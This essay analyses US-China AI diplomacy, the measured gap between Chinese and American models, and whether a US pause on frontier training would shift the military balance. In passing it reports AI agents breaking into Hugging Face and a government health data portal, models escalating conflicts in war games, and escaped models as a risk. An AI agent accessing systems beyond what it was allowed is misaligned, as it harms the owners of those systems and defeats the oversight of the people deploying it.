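In public, China offers global governance as its alternative to a slowdown. Xi proposed a world body to govern AI at the 2025 Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea, according to *China's Xi in the limelight at Pacific summit* (Regan, 2025). Trump had left the country the day before. In Geneva in September, the Chinese delegate said China's broader programme aimed to make international governance "more equitable", with all countries discussing it as equals.

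There is a good case for giving countries without frontier AI a say in the rules. An escaped model or an engineered pathogen could harm them, and they currently have little influence over how the United States and China manage the danger. They might also be more willing to help enforce rules they had helped to write.

Critics suspect China of stalling. One suspicion, which fits Dodge and Hochberg's account of China's motives, is that Beijing wants to slow down the leading country. Another is that years of talks among nearly 200 countries would let China look responsible while it built whatever it wanted. Making binding rules on autonomous weapons wait until "the conditions are mature" would suit that purpose, because China can decide for itself when they are.

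The claim that China is using AI diplomacy to slow the United States down has little support so far. A new world body could stop an American training run only if it had the power to set limits and the United States accepted them, and the United States has rejected much weaker measures. Long talks could more plausibly protect China from rules on its own weapons. But when such rules were discussed in Geneva, Russia and the United States did more than China to delay them.

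### What the record is evidence of

The record supports sceptics who predict that major states will refuse demanding limits, at least under their present governments. AI diplomacy provides no such support for the prediction that those states would sign and then cheat, because they have promised so little that cheating would be hard to identify. Evidence about cheating has to come from older treaties, and the three states' records on those differ.

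Russia seems the most likely of the three to stay outside any serious agreement on military AI. It is using drones in a war, thinks existing law is enough, and prefers a forum where it has a veto. After the three-way summit in Shenzhen, Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration he had just approved, according to The Korea Times. If Russia did sign, the Soviet biological weapons programme and the 9M729 missile would be good reasons to expect cheating. Russia's absence would matter less for a limit on frontier training, since it has few of the necessary chips.

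The United States is more likely to leave an agreement openly than to break it in secret. It withdrew from the ABM Treaty and the Iran deal, and in 2026 it refused to endorse the kind of text it had endorsed in 2024. China would therefore need an agreement that left it reasonably safe if a later US president withdrew.

China is the hardest to judge because it stayed out of the treaties that limited American and Russian missiles, and so has much less of a record of keeping or breaking demanding limits agreed with a rival. Sceptics mostly rely instead on German and Soviet cases and on China's conduct in trade. Those cases are relevant, but China's leaders need not behave as Soviet leaders did. If AI is a stag hunt, in which each state does best to cooperate when it expects the others to, treating China's defection as certain could help to bring it about.

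A government's refusal to limit military AI is also poor evidence about whether it would accept limits on superintelligence. An army gives up something useful when it agrees not to let drones choose their targets. A government that believed superintelligence would escape everyone's control would see far less to lose in promising not to build it. None of the three governments has yet acted as if it believed this, so their record can't show what they would do if they came to believe it.

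### Conduct that would count as evidence

Better evidence would have to come from actions that require a government to give something up. Several opportunities for such actions are likely in the next few years, and others could be arranged.

| Occasion | Sign that a state would keep a limit | Sign that it would not |
|---|---|---|
| An AI accident harms the other country | It gives a warning before anyone traces the cause | It hides what it knows, or closes the channel during an unrelated quarrel |
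| A new weapon conflicts with the Shenzhen principle | It changes the weapon or its orders | It says there was never an agreement |
| The Geneva experts draft rules in 2027 and 2028 | It accepts a binding rule against something its army wants | It accepts only definitions that exclude its own weapons |
| Someone proposes a trial inspection | It opens a data centre on equal terms | It demands access that it won't grant |

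A state that reports accidents faithfully might still cheat on a training limit, because it would gain much more by doing so. Refusing an inspection would not prove cheating either, since a government could refuse to protect its secrets, as Iraq did when it had little left to hide. A pattern of behavior over several years and more than one leader would be stronger evidence of whether a state would defect than any single case.

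Some conduct that will attract attention should carry very little weight in judging whether a state would defect. If a Chinese company trains a much larger model next year, that will be weak evidence that China can't be trusted, though critics may cite it as proof. China has made no promise against it, and American companies are doing the same. A friendly summit is equally weak evidence that the United States and China would keep an agreement. According to Ng, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", an assurance that doesn't extend to their successors.

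The incident channel may well provide the first real test. OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face, and VOA reports that Australia has accused another OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's systems, US officials would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether to tell Beijing before Chinese investigators worked out what had happened.

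## How far restraint would shift the military balance

Critics who fear that restraint would give China a military lead rely on four claims: that the limit slows American AI models, that China catches up in the meantime, that better models make China's armed forces stronger, and that the advantage lasts long enough to affect a war or a crisis. If each claim independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 41%. The first claim is false for an incident hotline, which doesn't slow anyone's models. A pause in frontier training does slow them by definition, so the argument over a pause is mostly about the other three claims.

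### How large the American lead is

Researchers usually measure the gap in months, by asking how long ago an American model performed as well as the best Chinese one does now. Edwards and Emberson, of the research group Epoch AI, used an index of many benchmarks to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed, so this is a rough proxy for the national gap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, covers hacking skills only. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, ran broader tests, including those in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The newest estimate is in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

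| Source | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 on average since January 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, many benchmarks | 7 on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, broad tests | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models, broad tests | About 6 |
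| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 |
| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | Chinese and US models | 6 to 7 |

The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's results, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 93%. Both scores are close to full marks, so this test can't show how far apart the models are. On a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%.

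The same problem affects a much smaller estimate. The Next Web (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March. That figure comes from Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two models. The best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. The 39-point difference implies that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time, though many of them were probably asking questions that both models could handle.

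CAISI's figures are close to Epoch AI's average, and it reached much the same result as the British institute on GLM-5.2's hacking skills. That is some evidence against The Decoder's suspicion that CAISI has a political agenda, though a US agency does have some reason to report that American companies are ahead.

The gap between Chinese and American models may have widened since the summer. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking skills for most of 2025, so the 4 to 7 months it found in 2026 looked like progress for China. But it warned that this didn't predict whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. A joint British and American test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), then found that this newer Chinese model was well below the latest American ones. Kimi K3 fell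 from third in the world on a general index in July to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) suggested that the gap could reach nine months.

These figures don't cover secret state programmes, because testers can compare only the models they can obtain. American companies have unreleased models, and the Chinese army may have some too. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* points out that neither government has much reason to reveal its progress or its problems, so outsiders tend to learn where the two countries really stand only when a model like DeepSeek's R1 comes out.

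A Chinese state project could pool chips that are now spread among many companies. The AI Futures Project thinks China could catch up or even take the lead this way, because the lead depends on how much computing power a single project has. It estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 10% of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. If China put its whole share into one project, that project would have roughly as much computing power as OpenAI.

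That would be enough to compete at the frontier, but other Chinese companies would have no chips left to serve their customers, and foreign governments would notice. China would also need somewhere to house the chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of China's largest, has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. A smaller secret project could start from stolen American weights. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, says frontier companies are far from ready to stop skilled state hackers. A secret programme might therefore be some months ahead of China's public models, but a lead of years over the American frontier seems unlikely.

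### What a pause would do to the lead

Let *L* be the leader's advantage in months, *P* the length of a pause in months, and *r* the rival's pace as a fraction of the leader's pace before the pause. If the leader stops completely, its advantage afterwards is

*L* − *rP*

The table applies this to a six-month American pause. A negative number means that China has moved ahead.

| China's pace during the pause | From a 7-month lead | From a 4-month lead |
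|---|---|---|
| Zero (a mutual pause) | 7 | 4 |
| Half the former US pace | 4 | 1 |
| The former US pace | 1 | −2 |
| One and a half times the former US pace | −2 | −5 |

At the former US pace, the same pause leaves the United States narrowly ahead or two months behind, depending on which estimate of the gap is right. Both estimates are within the range Epoch AI has observed since 2023. A president who ordered the pause would not know in advance which row or column applied.

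A mutual pause preserves the US lead if both sides comply. If China cheated with enough hidden chips to advance at a quarter of the pre-pause US pace, it would need 28 months to erase a seven-month lead, or 16 months to erase a four-month one. Inspectors and spies would have that long to find the project before China caught up, so a larger lead makes slow detection less dangerous. In a unilateral pause, the size of the lead limits how long the leader can safely stop.

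Milder measures would shorten the lead by less. A leader that slowed to half speed for six months, while its rival kept to the leader's former pace, would lose three months of its lead instead of the six it would lose by stopping entirely. By Lifland's estimate, the longer waiting period that Amodei proposed might shorten the lead by about two months.

A limit on computing power may also set a developer back less than it first appears to, because each step up in ability requires several times as much computation as the last. If more chips and better algorithms together multiply a company's effective computing power by ten each year, giving up half its chips would put it about 3.6 months behind, and the delay would not grow if that rate continued. But researchers also need chips for experiments, so having fewer could slow improvements in algorithms and lengthen the delay.

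### How much China's pace depends on America's

Chinese developers might not keep their present pace if American developers stopped. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares them to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but can't overtake it. American companies now spend more than half their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems and learns from its successes. A Chinese company can avoid much of that computation through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of an American one. Anthropic found that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

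ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, because Chinese developers benefit from following the leaders in many ways besides distillation. They read about methods that American companies have already proved, pay less for the same training problems, hire returning researchers, and may receive stolen secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without all these advantages, China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of 6 to 7. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in the Hindustan Times, thinks losing distillation alone could almost double a gap of three to six months.

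tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore ask what the gap would become if the United States slowed down. If Chinese companies could copy their way up to a paused American frontier at full speed, but advance only half as fast beyond it, they would take four months to close a four-month gap. In the other two months of a six-month pause, they would gain one month. The US would be one month behind at the end, not two. With a seven-month gap, copying would make no difference to the result, because China would still be a month short of the frontier.

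ChinaTalk concludes that slowing AI development by limiting computing power or automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. It also considers requiring companies to hold new models back from the public for longer, which would probably preserve the real gap because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. The delay might even widen the military gap if the US armed forces could use models that nobody else had access to.

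Cutting China off is not easy, however. Anthropic says its countermeasures have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but may not work for long. Chinese developers who could no longer copy might also do more of their own research, which would make them harder to slow down later. The estimates of how much copying helps come mostly from Americans, some of whom favour tighter controls or a slowdown.

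A pause could speed up China's AI development if it drove researchers to move there. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks they would move too slowly to matter. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, and leading Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much. But American companies were racing ahead throughout that period, and researchers might be more willing to leave if the government had forbidden their work. MIRI's draft treaty, however, would ban them from continuing it abroad.

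Anthropic claims that tighter chip controls and an end to distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. With a 12-month lead, the United States could pause for six months and still be six months ahead of a rival that kept to its former pace. Anthropic would profit from rules that held back its Chinese competitors, so its forecast needs independent support. But the case for protecting models before slowing down doesn't depend on the exact figure, because any cut in what China can copy lowers *r*.

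### From better models to better forces

Better models probably improve weapons fastest in cyber operations, since the code they write can be used directly. In one of AISI's tests, a model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as an American model released seven months earlier, at about half the cost. But nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

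A model can also be useful to an attacker without being the best available. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 used security patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. A patch shows where the flaw was, so an attacker who works quickly enough can attack users before they receive the fix.

China already has models capable of such attacks, which partly undercuts the claim that American restraint would give it a new weapon. Chinese hackers have also used American models. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations, and that a few of the attacks succeeded. Faster progress in American AI can therefore help Chinese hackers as well as American defenders, unless companies stop the hackers from using their models.

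The AI model is only one part of a longer targeting process. Fujimoto and Benz describe the US military's plan for linking its forces, which has three stages, "sense", "make sense" and "act", and relies on AI mostly in the second. Software can propose targets much faster than people can, as in the American strikes on Iran. But an army with 400 missiles to fire in a day gains little from a list of 4,000 targets, except the chance to choose better ones. It also needs sensors to find the targets and people to notice when the list is wrong. A model six months newer might improve the choice of targets, but it wouldn't increase the number of missiles.

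Frontier models matter even less to most of today's drones. In Ukraine, both sides have fitted drones with software that runs on a small onboard computer and keeps them on target after jamming cuts the operator's link. An army's strength in drones depends more on factories, batteries, explosives and trained crews. China already makes most of the world's small commercial drones, and it would keep that advantage whether or not American companies trained larger models. Better models could still help engineers write the software or coordinate large swarms, so frontier models may come to matter more.

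Armed forces are also slow to adopt new software. The Pentagon published its strategy for linking its forces in 2022, but Fujimoto and Benz note that in 2025 the US Government Accountability Office was still recommending that the Pentagon create a framework to guide investment and measure progress. The separate Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds. High test scores don't guarantee usefulness in civilian work either. In November Epoch AI tried six models, including the two with the highest scores on its index, on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

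Faster adoption can outweigh a lead in research. If the United States had a four-month lead but needed 24 months to bring a new model into service, while China needed 18, Chinese forces would have an equivalent model two months before American ones. A pause that removed the whole four-month lead would widen that gap to six months, but the Pentagon could offset the loss by shortening its adoption process by four months.

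There is less public evidence about the Chinese army. In testimony to Congress in April, Kyle Chan said that Chinese military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defence and attack. His testimony shows what they intend but not what their units can do. A large secret programme can still produce few usable weapons, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did. Without better evidence about adoption on both sides, nobody can calculate how many ships, missiles or battles a month's lead in models would equate to.

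### Pausing training and limiting military use

A pause on frontier training might leave existing military AI untouched. Armies could keep using the models they have, connect them to more weapons and sensors, and train small models for particular jobs. If the rules allowed it, they could also adapt existing large models with military data.

A pause might even free chips for this work. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than its total computing power. At that rate it would roughly double during a six-month pause, and most of the new capacity would probably be in the United States. If the United States and China had equally good models, the country with more chips could run more copies to search for software flaws or study satellite images. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage in computing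 power at about 16 to 1. The totals since 2022 imply about 7 to 1, though the two estimates probably count different things. At either ratio, the United States would still have a large advantage in computing power if it paused training.

Limits on military use affect armed forces directly. If American drones had to wait for human approval and Chinese ones didn't, an American drone that lost its link might have to give up its attack while a Chinese one carried on. The disadvantage would begin on the first day of a war, even if American companies had far better models. But it could be brief, because an army that had kept the software for autonomous attacks could switch it back on, whereas a laboratory couldn't quickly make up six months of missed research. The army's crews might not have practised with the software, however.

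A government could accept one kind of limit without the other, depending on whether it was more afraid of an uncontrollable superintelligence or of an accidental war. Critics who say "AI safety" would disarm the United States often treat the two kinds of limit as one policy.

### How long the shift would last

If a pause left American companies two months behind Chinese ones, but their larger supply of chips then let them progress 25% faster, they would catch up eight months after the pause ended. China would have to turn its lead into a usable military capability, and find a reason to use it, within those eight months. That seems unlikely for most weapons, which take years to develop and buy. But eight months would be plenty of time to exploit a newly discovered flaw in software that American power companies use.

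The critics' case is much stronger if AI begins to improve itself. If the first country to automate AI research then progressed ten times as fast as before, a two-month head start would give it 20 months' worth of ordinary progress before its rival had automated its own research. It might use some of that progress to find a way past the rival's defences, and the rival might never catch up. David Sacks, as quoted by 80,000 Hours, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." He is right if a short lead can become permanent in this way.

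If AI improves steadily instead, the side that is behind can catch up later. Experts disagree about which will happen and when. In the same collection, Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people, while Sarah Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. On Kreps's timeline, a six-month pause now would probably matter little by the time AGI arrived. The pause could come at the decisive moment if Brundage is right, but so could a catastrophic accident that it might have prevented.

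In the break-even model, restraint could be worthwhile even against a rival that was certain to cheat, if being overtaken did little military harm. That may be true of a short pause in steady conditions, but probably not of a long one just before AI started improving itself.

### Whether a lead makes its holder safer

All of this assumes that losing a lead is bad for the United States. The usual argument is that a lead deters war, since a rival that expects to lose is less likely to start one. An advantage in cyber defence also protects people directly. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best models to repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. If American companies stopped while Chinese ones continued, that time would shrink and might eventually run out. In a mutual pause, defenders could keep repairing flaws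 while the attackers' models did not improve.

Another argument is that narrowing the gap is itself dangerous. According to power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958, a major war is most likely when a rising state has nearly caught up with the dominant one. On this view, a pause that cut the American lead from seven months to one could make Beijing bolder. But Organski was writing about states' overall strength, built up over decades, and equality in AI models wouldn't by itself make China equal to the United States in submarines, allies or money.

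The main argument on the other side is the security dilemma. Kreps draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who observed that states tend to assume the worst when they can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI makes the two especially hard to tell apart. If Washington trains a model to find flaws in American power stations, Beijing has to consider that the same model could find flaws in Chinese ones. Beijing also can't count the model as it would count missiles, so it may overestimate the American lead.

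A growing lead could then provoke the attack it was supposed to deter. A government that thinks it has a 40% chance of winning a confrontation this year and a 10% chance in two years has a reason to act this year. Brundage warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Japan faced a similar choice in 1941, when American shipbuilding was accelerating. The attack could also be sabotage short of war. Those who propose deterrence by sabotage expect states to interfere with each other's AI projects for the same reason.

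A race also encourages haste. A company with a four-month lead can't spend six months on testing without falling behind, and the company behind it has even less time to spare. Brundage says competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will be worse once governments use AI widely for national security. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which models escalated conflicts in war games. Such models would be more dangerous if an army skipped testing to stay ahead.

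Supporters of a lead can reply that the United States has been ahead in AI since 2023 without provoking an attack. This is only slightly reassuring, because the lead has been too small and too slow to affect China's nuclear deterrent. The danger Brundage describes comes when a rival thinks a lead will soon affect its deterrent.

Both sides of the debate can also find support in the early Cold War. Fujimoto and Benz note that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons through the 1940s and 1950s and tried to keep its lead by building more. The Soviet Union never attacked it. But Kreps points out that there were also crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, and several near misses. The United States had lost much of its advantage by the early 1960s. The treaties limiting missiles and missile defences came afterwards, when neither country could expect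 to win a nuclear war.

Both arguments are weaker if, as James Fearon thinks, AGI won't overturn nuclear deterrence. China would have less reason to attack early, and the United States would have less to fear from a Chinese lead, as long as American submarines survived. Fearon worries more that AGI could help individuals and small groups build weapons of mass destruction. A lead over China offers little protection against that. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biological questions more readily than American models do, and anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards.

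Kreps reaches the opposite conclusion to Brundage. She thinks the most dangerous period is the uncertain one before AGI arrives, which a pause would prolong, so a fast and fairly open race might be safer than a slow and secret one. Once AGI arrives, it could help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret their actions.

This argument depends heavily on Kreps's assumption that governments can see roughly how large each other's training runs are and how well the resulting models perform. She concedes that a state which reveals its progress while its rival hides may put itself at a disadvantage. The tools she suggests, such as tracking computing power and checking data centres' energy use, are mostly the ones inspectors would need to verify a pause. Rivals willing to accept these tools during a race would probably accept at least some of them under an agreement. If they refused them, a faster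 race would be just as secret as a pause and would leave less time to correct mistakes.

Karl Mueller suggests that a leading state can make a preventive attack less likely by reassuring its rival, for example through openness or shared technology. A verified slowdown would be one form of reassurance. It would probably reassure Beijing more if the United States slowed down while clearly ahead, because a state that slows down only after losing its lead may seem to have had no choice.

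American policy gives little sign of how large a lead over China the United States would need before it could slow down. When Qian put that question to people in Washington, none had a clear answer. Amodei wants the lead to be as large as possible. Without a definite figure, any lead can seem too small to risk, and Beijing has no reason to expect that the United States will ever stop trying to increase it. Washington could instead say that it would begin to slow down once it was nine months ahead, and still refuse to let the lead fall below three months. It could then pause for six months if China kept to its former pace, or for twelve if China moved half as fast.
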